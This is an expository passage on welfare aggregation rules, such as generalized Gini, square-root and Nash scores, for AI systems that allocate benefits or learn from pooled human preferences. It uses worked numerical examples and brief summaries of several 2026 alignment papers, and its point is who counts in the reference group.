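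Systems that act in stages may also abandon their own plans. Suppose a junction controller has already given the first road 4 units, and can now give 6 units to the second road or 3 to each. The worse-off road gets a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4. If the controller counts the earlier benefit, it should choose the first option, because (4, 6) scores 4.5 and (7, 3) scores 4. If it counts only the new units, it should choose the second, because (3, 3) scores 3 and (0, 6) scores 1.5. Siddique and colleagues describe such reversals for the generalized Gini rule when a system gives later rewards less weight, and show that using long-run averages can avoid them.

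A separable rule does not prevent this kind of reversal. The square-root rule also ranks (4, 6) above (7, 3), by 4.45 to 4.38, and (3, 3) above (0, 6), by 3.46 to 2.45. Separability lets a system ignore people its decision does not affect, but not the earlier lives of the people it does affect. A system that counts only the benefits it provided itself may misjudge an affected person's level under either rule.

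### Training on many people's preferences

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors applies a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody deliberately chose one. The reference group is then the people who supplied the comparisons.

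Such comparisons may not contain enough information for any of the welfare rules discussed here. If Ann prefers one answer and Bob prefers the other, we still don't know who would gain more, or who is worse off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Its method limits how far a model's average benefit can fall short of the best achievable for each of several groups that the designers specify in advance. The groups may overlap, and the method needs more data when the smallest group is a smaller share of the population. In experiments with people's ratings of coffee and with artificial ratings, the method reduced the shortfall in every group tested.

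This approach treats each group as its own reference group and protects the group's average, rather than weighting people by rank or level. A badly served person in a well-served group therefore gets no special protection.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains robots on feedback from many users and evaluates them by the users' average benefit, by how well they serve the worst-served users, and by the Nash score, which multiplies the users' benefits together. The average is separable, and so is the Nash score, because multiplying positive numbers gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. If the second score depends only on the single worst-served user, it is a form of maximin and so isn't separable.

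*LEMUR* (2026) calculates a generalized Gini score for the "teachers" whose preferences guide a simulated running robot. It uses the score only to check how well the final compromise serves them, not as a target for training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a welfare function to allocate human feedback among personas, which represent people with different preferences. The function compares how well the training data capture each persona's preferences, not how well anyone's life goes.

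In all of this work, the reference group consists of people or personas whose preferences are in the data. The model may also affect many people who gave no feedback, and neither kind of rule justifies leaving them out. Suppose a change in a model's behaviour raises welfare from 4 to 9 for each of two people who gave feedback, but lowers it from 16 to 1 for a third person who gave none. If we count only the first two, both rules favour the change. If we count all three, the sum of square roots falls from 8 to 7, and the generalized Gini score with weights of 5, 3 and 1 falls from 48 to 41.
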